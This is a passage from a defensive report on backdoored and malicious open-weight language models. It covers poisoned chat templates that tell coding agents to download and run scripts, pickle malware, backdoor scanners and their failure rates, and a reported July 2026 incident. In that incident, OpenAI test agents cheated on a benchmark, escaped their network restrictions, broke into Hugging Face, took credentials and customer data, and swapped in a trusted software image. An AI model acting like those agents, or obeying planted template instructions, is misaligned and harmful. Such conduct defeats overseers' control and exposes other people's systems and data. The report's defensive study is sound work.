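Differential privacy with ε = 4 stopped the attack completely, but it also removed more than half of the improvement intended from fine-tuning. The attacker's code could also switch it off, because both run in the same program. Li and colleagues recommend not running code supplied with a model by default and removing credentials from training data. A company that discovers the malicious code after fine-tuning should also discard the fine-tuned weights, because they now contain the secrets.

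### Who can collect the data

| Attacker's way in | Who can collect the data | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Altered graph on a shared server | Another customer who knows the trigger | Other users' answers, and often their questions |
| Data traps in the weights | Someone with a copy of the finished weights | Dozens of training examples |
| Backdoor planted by the publisher | Anyone who knows the trigger and can query the finished model | Up to 76.3% of the training questions, or 94.9% in ideal conditions |
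| Malicious model code | Anyone who knows the query format and can query the finished model | More than 98% of secrets when there are few of them |

A company that runs the model only for its own staff keeps outside customers out of the batch, but an employee could still read answers meant for the payroll department. Keeping the finished weights private is a good defence against data traps because the attacker would have to steal them. If the company publishes its fine-tuned model, the attacker can download it.

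Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent the two attacks that work through queries. A public chatbot or a free trial would give the original publisher all the access they need. Restricting the model to staff would keep the publisher out unless they had help inside the company. Zhang and colleagues suggest developing filters that block answers matching the training data. These might catch repeated questions but could miss disguised secrets.

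The company can also make stolen data less useful, for example by canceling a leaked access key within minutes of discovering the theft. But it can't change a patient's medical history. Details like that are worth removing before training, because then none of the three attacks on training data can recover them.

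## Malicious model packages and the record of real attacks

Criminals already steal passwords through code that comes with downloaded models, using much simpler methods than those in Li and colleagues' experiment. The malicious code usually runs as soon as someone loads the model and does not depend on the weights. Several of the fake models contained no working weights.

### What comes with the weights

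A downloaded model is usually a folder of files. The weights take up most of the space, and smaller files specify how to assemble the model and format a conversation. An attacker can hide code or instructions in three parts of this package.

The most familiar kind of malicious model package is a serialised file, which stores data from a running program so that another program can rebuild it later. Many older checkpoints use Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the data, and the loading program carries them out as it reads them. If an attacker adds an instruction to start another program, loading the model gives the attacker remote code execution. Newer formats such as Safetensors store only the numbers and their labels, so loading them doesn't run any code.

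A package can also include custom code, which a model needs if standard software doesn't support its design. Users normally have to change a setting before this code will run, but a model that needs the code won't load until they do.

The third part is the chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into the single piece of text the model reads. It marks who wrote each message and can add standing instructions. It runs on every prompt and can read what the user typed, so an attacker can write a template that adds a hidden instruction only when a trigger appears. The resulting behavior looks just like a backdoor in the weights, but restoring the original template removes it.

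| Altered part | When it takes effect | Model poisoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or computational graph | While the model writes an answer | Yes |
| Serialised file | When someone loads the model | No, ordinary malware |
| Custom model code | When someone loads, trains or runs the model | No, unless it also corrupts the weights |
| Chat template | On every prompt | No, configuration tampering |

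Li and colleagues' attack falls under the exception in the third row because their code made the model memorise secrets during fine-tuning. None of the criminals' uploads found so far is known to have done anything similar.

### Fake models that carried malware

In February 2025, ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files connected the victim's computer to a fixed address, from which the attacker could control it. The site's scanner, Picklescan, had missed them. It relied on a list of known dangerous functions, and researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, had found dangerous functions that weren't on the list. According to CyberScoop, Hugging Face quickly removed the models after ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January, and the scanner gained better checks for such files.

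Better checks did not keep malicious models off Hugging Face. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (Ali, 2026) describes a fake version of an Alibaba model that contained a 10-kilobyte pickle file and no real weights. It stayed on the site for three days in March 2026 and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the site had either found no issue or not yet finished.

In May, the same researcher found a model that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe but left available to the public. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) says the model's files read sensitive data and environment variables and contacted outside servers when loaded. The warning helps only people who read it, and automated systems that download models probably don't check for it.

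The most downloaded upload by far imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a genuine open-weight release. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) reports that the uploader copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a program that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers. The security company HiddenLayer discovered the fake. According to Hive Security, it appeared on 7 May 2026 and became the top trending model on Hugging Face within 18 hours.

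Nobody knows how many of the 244,000 downloads led to an infection. The malware worked only on Windows, and only if someone ran the added program. Automated systems also download models, and the attackers may have inflated the count to climb the trending list. But even a 1% infection rate would mean about 2,400 infected computers.

Some attackers want computing power instead of passwords. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes fake models that used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

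AI agents have started to produce these fakes as well. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the software security company JFrog discovered on 24 November. An agent uploaded a supposed fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.2 whose custom code stole credentials. Fourteen seconds later, the code ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's access key and database password. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second fake, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog saw no sign that the code had stolen anything from a real victim.

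Other criminals use Hugging Face only as free web hosting. *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes pages that offered game cheats and steered visitors towards malware. Even a very large count of "malicious pages on Hugging Face" could therefore include no poisoned models.

These attackers needed only an account on a public site. A sandbox without real credentials would have protected the victims' passwords, and refusing pickle files and custom code would have stopped most of the fake models from running code.

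### Tampered chat templates

Chat templates let an attacker get backdoor-like behaviour without training anything. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (2026) tested tampered templates on 18 open-weight models. When the trigger was present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In a second test, the models included the attacker's web address in more than 80% of triggered answers. Answers to ordinary prompts showed no measurable change, and Hugging Face's automated scans flagged none of the templates.

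These success rates are similar to Kerkoporta's, although writing a web address is easier than completing a tool call during a coding task. Kerkoporta required retraining the model, whereas an attacker who tampers with a template needs only a text editor and a copy of someone else's model.

Criminals were using templates by November 2026. Malspark, a project run by a researcher known as Root0ne, scanned all public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the total as 3,273,389 repositories, of which 226,310 held models in GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. All five malicious models were in that format.

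ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) explains how poisoned models from two accounts worked. Two models from one account had a trojan attached to the model file, a disguised program that gives an attacker remote control. On 26 November, the uploader changed the models' templates so that every reply would begin with a command to start the trojan. Three models from the other account targeted coding agents with command-line access. Whenever the user's message contained a very common question phrase, these models' templates gave the agent instructions to download and run a script.

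The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Malspark's headline is a count of downloads. The two models with the trojan accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before 26 November got the trojan without the instruction to start it. Even with the new template, the command was part of a reply, so an ordinary chat program would only display it, and the user would have to copy and run it.

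The other three models, with 482 downloads, were more dangerous to anyone who connected them to an agent, because their trigger was so common that the payload would have had many chances to run. The same trigger would also have made the attack easy to notice, since the agent would keep trying to download a script in response to simple questions. Nobody has published an attack success rate or confirmed an infection. A harness that asked for approval before each command would have given the user a chance to block the download.

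The uploaders advertised all five models as "uncensored", which suggests they hoped to benefit from the demand for abliterated models.

*Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026) reports that Hugging Face blocked the five models. When Faisal wrote about the case on 28 November, a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models. Taking a model down also doesn't protect people who have already downloaded it.

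### PoisonGPT

The best-known case of someone passing off a model with altered weights as the original was a demonstration by the company Mithril Security. In July 2023, Mithril altered GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. Mithril then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a publisher name that left one letter out of "EleutherAI", and called the result PoisonGPT.

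The altered model scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original on a standard benchmark, so a user who compared scores would not have noticed the change. Checking the publisher's name would have exposed it. Mithril wanted to show that users can't easily tell where a model came from, and was promoting its own tool for proving a model's origin.

PoisonGPT counts as model poisoning because Mithril changed the model's weights. But the payload was one false answer, Mithril itself disclosed the experiment, and no one has identified anyone it harmed. The fake OpenAI release in 2026 used much the same disguise to commit a real crime, but its makers relied on ordinary malware.

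### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Someone who broke into a site that hosts models could alter models people already trust, without having to set up a fake publisher. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got far enough into Hugging Face's systems to make this a serious concern. No person had told them to break in, and no backdoor was involved.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of their safeguards for the test (OpenAI, 2026). An internal research model took most of the actions that followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents had no direct internet access, but they gained it by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the service that fetched software packages for them. They then guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test.

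The guess wasn't useful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating in another way. They carried on because they wrongly believed the scoring program also checked how they had solved the task.

OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents got into Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that they gave write access to the site. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and flaws in that process let the agents first obtain the servers' passwords and then run commands on the servers. The site was vulnerable in much the same way as a user who loads a malicious pickle file, because its software could run code from a stranger's file.

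The agents ran commands on 41 servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also gained administrator-level access to a cluster (a group of machines managed together), downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging system. They went from access to a single server to control across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

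The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also took customer data. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which says the agents accessed five customer datasets that seemed to be connected to the test. They also read some operational records about searches. OpenAI says its agents copied some private data into public datasets, where other people could have read it.

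Neither company has reported any change to a hosted model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its published software was clean. The later timeline is more definite and says that, apart from the five datasets, no customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected. The agents came closest on 13 July, when they changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed an update to its software, but no release included the update.

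This is good evidence that the models are intact, but it isn't proof. Hugging Face based its timeline on the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered, and there may have been others. The strongest reason to believe the models are intact is that the agents were trying to get answers to a test, and altering someone's model would not have helped with that. An attacker with the same access and a different aim might have replaced a popular checkpoint. The 14 credentials could at least have let such an attacker alter their owners' models.

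The agents attempted this kind of substitution inside OpenAI. They replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's store with their own, under the same name, so that a machine requesting the original would run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that someone had taken over Artifactory as an administrator, but the tests resumed two days later. The agents were back on the internet the following day.

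Hugging Face has since closed the flaws in its dataset processing, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters will run. These changes make the site harder to break into, but they don't help anyone judge whether a model uploaded openly by its publisher has a backdoor.

### Why no weight backdoor has been confirmed

There appears to be no public, confirmed case of an attacker using a backdoor in a model's weights against a victim. The criminals' uploads involved malware or templates, PoisonGPT was a demonstration, and CrowdStrike could not establish why DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code.

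Such attacks may be rare, since malware gives criminals a much quicker return. A password stealer works on the first person who runs it, whereas a backdoored model has to become popular, encounter its trigger and have access to something valuable. The makers of the fake Qwen2 model didn't have to supply a working model, but a backdoor attacker has to build one that works well enough for people to keep it. Cost can't be what deters attackers, since Paxton-Fear and Mada each spent less than $100.

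The other possibility is that these attacks happen but people don't notice them. Researchers found the malicious uploads by looking for code and suspicious instructions, and a backdoor in the weights contains neither. Malspark's scan covered more than three million models and can't have tested how each one behaves, so its result of five is almost no evidence about their weights. If a poisoned agent did leak a company's data, investigators might well blame prompt injection.

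The lack of reports still sets a rough limit on how common these attacks are, but the limit depends on how often victims would find the cause, which nobody has measured. If each attack had a 1% chance of coming to light, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 61% after 50 attacks (0.99⁵⁰) and less than 1% after 500. If each attack had only a 0.1% chance of coming to light, the chance of hearing about none of 500 would be about 61%.

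It seems unlikely that attackers have used weight backdoors on a large scale so far. Thieves eventually use or sell what they steal, and if many victims had been running the same model, someone would probably have linked the thefts to it. A few targeted attacks are much harder to rule out, because a spy who wanted one company's files would need to succeed only once, and the company might never learn of the theft.

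The past record is also a poor guide to the next few years. Stealing data through a model's tool calls makes sense only if many people connect downloaded models to private files and command lines, which they have only recently started doing. Three of the models that Malspark found already targeted those people. Their makers put the instructions in templates, which are easy to read and replace. If model sites start checking templates properly, attackers will have more reason to put the same instructions in the weights.

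## Screening models before use and limiting the damage

Reading a model's weights won't reveal a backdoor the way reading a chat template can reveal a malicious instruction. Someone who downloads a model has to look for indirect signs of a backdoor or rely on evidence of where the model came from. Both kinds of check can miss a poisoned model, so limiting what the model can do once it is running also matters.

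### Two ways to search for a backdoor

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme to detect backdoors in finished models. Research teams built detectors, and separate test teams ran them on models the builders had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches.

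Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. It does much worse on large models, where a backdoor's traces are tiny relative to the rest of the weights. However, the weight-analysis detector that Zeng and colleagues built for Lazarus edits did well on models with billions of weights, probably because a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few neurons.

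Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computing, but it was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's contests, especially as the models grew. It is difficult to use on language models because there are so many inputs to search. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about a million years to try them all. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models.

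The programme also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model can learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it much like a backdoor. These "natural" trojans are real weaknesses, but a scanner detecting one is poor evidence that the publisher sabotaged the model.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to avoid most of that search. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well. When a tester gives such a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often writes out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner uses this in four steps:

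1. It collects 510 outputs from the suspect model, varying how randomly the model chooses its tokens.
2. It picks out strings that keep recurring in those outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores how much each one acts like a trigger.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

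score = γA + δH + ζD

A is the attention from the question to the candidate, meaning how much the candidate affects the model's processing of the question. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answer, which falls when the model switches to a fixed payload. D measures how likely the model's usual answer still is, and it falls when the payload replaces that answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each measure counts, and the candidates with the lowest scores are the most likely triggers.

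The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one of the smallest models, a single punctuation mark from the trigger was enough. How much of the trigger is needed differs a lot between models, with no clear relationship to size.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the 47, the payload was a fixed, hostile sentence. The table shows how many of those 41 the scanner detected.

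| Model | Detected |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen (1.5 billion) | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion) | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4 reasoning (14 billion) | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models (7 and 13 billion) | 2 of 2 |

In total, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88%. It beat two earlier detectors in every comparison, even though one of them required the payload in advance. In the five models it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked the trigger outside the top ten. None of its candidates affected those models, so they looked clean.

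All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the result shows that the scanner works across many models but not whether it can find other backdoors. Poisoned examples made up half of the training set, which probably made them easier for the model to memorise and for the scanner to recover. By comparison, Hu and colleagues' poisoned web text made up at most 0.1% of the training data.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

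The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when triggered. The scanner detected five, although in one case the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger. That string still exposed the model because it more than doubled the rate of insecure code. To measure that rate, the researchers had to run a program that checks code for flaws. The scanner can search for a trigger without information about the payload, but its last step has to measure a particular behavior, and a tester who didn't suspect insecure code might not check for it.

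Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on payloads that were tool calls. It might do well on many of the agent backdoors, because they write the same command every time, much like a fixed sentence. But the scanner puts its candidate triggers at the start of an ordinary question, whereas a Kerkoporta trigger arrives in a tool's output partway through a task. The backdoors in some Kerkoporta models also need a particular tool to be present. Syros and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model in the harness that will run it.

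Triggers that depend on meaning may be harder to find than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. The experiment used short outputs and a single randomness setting, so it wasn't a full test of the scanner, but it suggests that some backdoors rarely show up in sampled outputs. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover meaning-based triggers when the tester already knows the payload. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

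Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits of the scanner. It needs the model's files, so it can't be used on models that customers can only access through a company's online service. It may also miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

### When most alarms are false

Zeng and colleagues' detector caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. Nobody knows how common altered models are, but if one checkpoint in 1,000 is altered, a public model site that scans 1,000 of them would get:

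true alarms = 1 × 0.914 ≈ 0.9

false alarms = 999 × 0.097 ≈ 97

The site couldn't reasonably block every flagged model, because it would be blocking almost a tenth of its honest uploads.

Hugging Face has about 3.3 million public model repositories. If each contained one checkpoint, the detector would flag about 3,000 altered models and 317,000 clean ones, and miss about 280 altered ones. Spending an hour on each flagged model would take about 160 people working full time for a year.

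A second check would help a lot if it made different mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, one of the AI auditors that Zeng and colleagues tested, flagged 72.8% of edited checkpoints and only 1% of clean ones. If its mistakes were independent of the detector's, running it on the 98 flagged models would leave about 0.7 true alarms and 1 false one, so around 40% of the remaining alarms would be right. The two checks together would miss a third of the altered models. The mistakes probably aren't independent, though, because the researchers designed the detector partly around what the auditors had looked for.

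Without a second check, the detector's false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. A tester would need to scan more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to establish that rate. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is far too few to show whether it could run unsupervised on a large site.

A larger share of alarms would be correct if the site scanned only suspicious uploads, such as those from new accounts that imitate well-known publishers. If one in ten of those uploads were altered, about half of the alarms would be correct. A clean result also helps a person choosing a model. In the original example, it cuts the chance of a Lazarus edit from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, but it provides almost no information about other kinds of backdoor.

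### Removing a backdoor

The owner of a flagged model can throw it away or try to clean it. In November 2026, Antipov reported on three new cleaning methods. One removes the backdoor's influence from LoRA adapters, the weights that LoRA training adds to a model. This method cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. Another adds separate components to the model during fine-tuning and steers any backdoor into one of them, which the developer then switches off. In most tests, this cut the success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%. This second method suits a company that fine-tunes on data it doesn't trust, but can't help someone who downloads a finished model.

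Even a 10% attack success rate isn't safe for an agent that encounters its trigger often, since 20 independent attempts would give about an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰).

The remaining method is the most useful to someone with a suspicious download, because it requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, compare it to vaccination. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model and trains a different, made-up backdoor into each. Every copy has a partner trained only on clean examples. The defender then calculates how each made-up backdoor changed the weights:

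Δ = (W_b − W) − (W_c − W) = W_b − W_c

W stands for the suspect model's weights, W_b for the weights of the copy with the made-up backdoor, and W_c for those of its clean partner. W cancels out, so the defender needs no clean original. If very different backdoors repeatedly change the same components, those components probably help connect triggers to payloads in general. The defender suppresses them in the suspect model, then briefly fine-tunes it to repair the damage this causes.

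Li and Kim also found why simpler edits to a model's weights tend to fail to remove a backdoor. In a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, they reversed the changes that poisoned training had made to one group of neighbouring layers at a time. The backdoor survived unless the group included at least twelve layers in a row, because the model had stored the link between trigger and payload many times over.

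They tested the method on models with 7 to 13 billion weights and report that it consistently removed payloads that changed the tone of an answer, refused a request or inserted code. None of the payloads was a tool call. The method searches for traces left by training, and nobody has shown that it would find a Lazarus edit, which changes a few neurons directly.

Other results suggest caution about cleaning in general. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that training a model to unlearn a backdoor can redirect the trigger to a different wrong answer, so a defender who tested only for the original payload would think the model was clean. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studied backdoors in the component that finds documents for a search agent. The trigger cut the agent's score on one set of questions from 54.0 to 25.6, and the triggered score was still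 25.5 after further training on 27,500 clean examples. The researchers also planted a decoy backdoor and removed it, hoping to remove the original with it, but the original remained.

Cleaning can also damage a harmless model. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested a method for cleaning adapters on one that had no backdoor and had learned to give short replies. The average reply grew from 56 characters to 119, so the adapter had lost much of what its owner trained it to do. Cleaning every model flagged in the earlier example would put about 97 harmless models at risk for each poisoned one. The owner may not notice the damage. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors by altering a model's internal activity, and found that multiple-choice tests can miss the harm this does to written answers.

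Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. If a trusted copy of the model exists, replacing the suspect one is safer than trying to repair it.

### What a model's history can prove

Finding a trusted copy of a model depends on provenance, the record of where the model came from and who has changed it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, quoted by Pogorelec, says provenance matters so much because "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe."

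Most altered models come with the name of their base model, so anyone can compare the two. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises doing this before deployment and after every update. If the weights match a base model from a reliable source, nobody has changed them since its release. The comparison would not detect a backdoor already in the base model, or a tampered computational graph or chat template unless it includes those files.

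The comparison is much less useful for a model that its publisher openly fine-tuned, such as a Kerkoporta model. Harabor and colleagues raise the same problem for abliterated models, which all differ from their originals.

Measuring how far an adapter shifts the internal pattern that a model uses to refuse requests may help identify backdoors. In *LoRA-Patch* (2026), five backdoored adapters for Llama 3.1 8B shifted this pattern much further than a clean one did. The test requires no knowledge of the trigger, but one clean adapter is very little to compare with. The test would presumably also flag an adapter that someone had openly trained to refuse less.

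A digital signature is a narrower check than a comparison, because a valid one proves only that the holder of a secret key approved exactly these files. The publisher calculates a fingerprint of the model's files, a short number that changes if any part of them changes, and signs it with the secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This check would expose a Lazarus edit that an insider made after signing, provided the insider couldn't use the secret key.

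If someone poisons a model before it is signed, the signature will still be valid, because it covers the fingerprint of the poisoned model. The signing program can't distinguish good weights from bad ones. A company that unknowingly trained on poisoned web text would sign its model in good faith, and a Kerkoporta attacker could sign their own upload. The user also has to check whose key it is, because PoisonGPT could have carried a valid signature under its publisher's misspelled name.

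Signatures also stop applying when someone converts or compresses a model, because the new files have a different fingerprint. Whoever made the new version can sign it, but users must then trust that person as well as the original publisher.

Records of training data list what the developer says went into the model. They are most useful after someone discovers a poisoned dataset, because companies with good records can quickly find which of their models used it. They don't prove that the listed data is clean. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, an accurate record would have named a respected collection of web text without revealing the poison mixed into it. A dishonest publisher can also leave a dataset out. Repeating the training would reveal some omissions, but few customers could afford to retrain a large model.

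### Why input filters miss a hostile model

Many companies already filter the text that goes into their agents, mainly to stop prompt injection. These filters look for hostile instructions in web pages, emails and users' messages. Their designers assume that the model itself is trustworthy and that any attack comes from outside.

A backdoor can be triggered by input that contains no instruction, such as the current date, a company's own file path or a question about caring for a relative. A filter could block a known trigger, but a company can't run an agent for long without letting it see the date. Zhang and Pei note that early attacks used odd words that could look out of place, while newer ones use phrases that fit naturally into the conversation.

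Filters have often missed even the parts of these attacks that arrive as text. Matsuoka reports that 81% to 87% of the replies from Back-Reveal's server got past filters built with two common safety tools, LLM Guard and NeMo Guardrails.

Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text doesn't protect against a backdoor in its weights, and an attacker who controls the weights can undo that training. Checking the agent's actions from outside the model, before they are carried out, has a better chance of stopping the attack. An upload of passwords to an unknown address is equally suspicious whether a web page or a backdoor caused it.

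### Limiting what a poisoned model can do

The table shows how four common restrictions would affect the attacks. The entries are inferences from how each attack works, because none of the experiments tested all four. The sandbox here has no network access or real credentials, and contains only a copy of the user's files.

| Attack | Least privilege | Sandbox | Outbound limits | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
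| Kerkoporta deletes the project's files | Protects other projects | Only the copy is lost | No effect | Works if the person notices |
| Lazarus or poisoned web text makes the agent run a downloaded program | Limits what the program can reach | Stops the download | Stop downloads from unapproved addresses | Works if the person notices |
| SilentCall uploads passwords | Works if the agent has no passwords | Nothing useful to upload | Stop the upload | Works if the person notices |
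| Back-Reveal leaks a user's profile | Works if the task doesn't need the profile | Works, but the agent can't search the web | Stop requests to unapproved sites | Unlikely to help |
| A coding model writes a vulnerability | No effect | No effect | No effect | Works if a reviewer finds the flaw |
| An altered graph copies other users' answers | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The restrictions don't stop the last attack, because it happens inside the model while it does its authorised job. Defending against it calls for Küchler and colleagues' proof that requests stay separate. The restrictions also don't stop a poisoned model from wrongly approving a person or a document, which needs a fixed rule.

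**Least privilege** is the oldest of these ideas. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who wanted systems in which "the default situation is lack of access". Coding agents, by contrast, usually start with the user's access to files, credentials and the network, and the user has to remove whatever the agent doesn't need.

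Restricting an agent takes away little of its usefulness when its job is narrow, such as answering questions about one set of documents. A general assistant is much harder to restrict because nobody knows in advance what it will need. It may stop halfway through a task to ask for access, and a busy user will be tempted to grant too much. Matsuoka describes the choices that made Back-Reveal possible, a readable memory and unrestricted web requests, as "realistic but avoidable". Avoiding them still means giving up some convenience, since an assistant is less useful if it can't remember its user.

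**Isolated execution** covers more of the table than any other measure, but it interferes with work. A coding agent in a sealed sandbox can't install a missing package or test its program against a live database. People therefore make exceptions, and each one is a possible way out, as the package service was for OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The work also has to leave the sandbox. If a poisoned model has put a vulnerability in the code, the sandbox protects the developer's computer but not the company that deploys the code.

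**Outbound restrictions** are most practical for an agent that contacts a few known services. A list of approved addresses stops most of the reported downloads and leaks, even if nobody has recognised the backdoor. It works poorly for a research assistant that has to read unfamiliar websites, and data can still leave through an approved service.

The restriction has to cover every kind of outgoing traffic. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a poisoned agent that leaks data through DNS, the system computers use to turn a website's name into a numerical address. A company that restricts only web requests could miss this kind of leak.

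**Human approval** works better when a person has fewer calls to review. If an agent makes 300 tool calls a day and each takes ten seconds to check, the reviewer needs 50 minutes a day, and most people would soon start approving calls without reading them. If only 15 calls need approval, checking them takes two and a half minutes. Microsoft's guidance therefore limits approval to high-impact calls, such as those that run commands or change permissions.

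Requiring a person to approve high-impact actions works well for an office assistant that rarely takes them. A coding agent runs commands all day, so its user has to choose between constant interruptions and a looser rule. A looser rule could miss an attack like Back-Reveal, whose leak looks like an ordinary web search and wouldn't count as high-impact. The person approving an action also needs to see the exact call the harness is about to run, not the model's summary of it.

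**Logging** can reveal an attack that a company might otherwise never learn about, but it doesn't stop any of the attacks in the table. The harness should write the log, since a poisoned model could leave things out, and store it where the agent can't change it. After a leak, the log shows which files the agent read and which passwords the company needs to replace.

A log that records everything the model read and identifies the exact checkpoint could also help investigators determine whether a backdoor caused the leak. They can run the same session many times on both the suspect model and a trusted copy. If both make the malicious call, a prompt injection is the more likely cause, but if only the suspect model does, investigators should examine its weights much more closely. Such a log contains private messages and documents, so the company has to protect it as carefully as the data the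 agent was using.

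## Which attackers are realistic

Few companies can apply every restriction to every agent, so most must judge who is likely to attack them. Six kinds of attacker could get a backdoor into a model a company uses. These attackers differ more in how much control they have over who runs the model than in technical skill.

### Six ways in

Anyone can post text on the web in the hope of poisoning pretraining data, but they can't choose which developer collects it or who uses the finished model. At most, they can pick a trigger that occurs mainly at the target, such as the company file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment. They also have to wait for a developer to train and release a model, which can take many months. The 250-document study only made models produce gibberish, though a commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, cites it as evidence that poisoning could leave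 a model open to sabotage.

A supplier of fine-tuning data or agent traces has more influence over the model and can choose its victims a little more precisely. Traces from a hospital's customer service agent would mostly attract people building agents for hospitals. The publisher of an altered checkpoint can also target a group by advertising the model for one profession, but neither attacker can make a particular company use what they publish.

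An insider or intruder with write access to a company's models can choose a specific victim and find out which tools its agent has. Someone with that much access could often just steal the data, but a backdoor can keep working after their access ends. An intruder may lose access when the company changes its passwords, while the altered weights stay in use. The agent may also have permissions that the insider lacks. For example, an engineer who can update the model but can't open the payroll records could get them through an agent that can.

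A hosting service has less need for a backdoor because it receives its customers' requests and can read them or change the answers. In June 2026, China's security ministry warned developers about grey-market relay services, which pass requests on to foreign models. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports fears of privacy breaches and illicit data trading, and a relay could cause both without changing any weights. A conversion service, which compresses or reformats models for other people to run, has more use for a backdoor because it loses contact with the model once a customer downloads it.

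The model's own developer controls all of its training and can reach everyone who uses it.

| Attacker | Access needed | Choice of victim | How the trigger arrives | Permissions required | Evidence outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider posting web text | A page or comment that a developer copies | Very little, except through the trigger | In the victim's own files, or in text planted online | A command line and a network connection | Unwanted text in web crawls, but no known backdoor |
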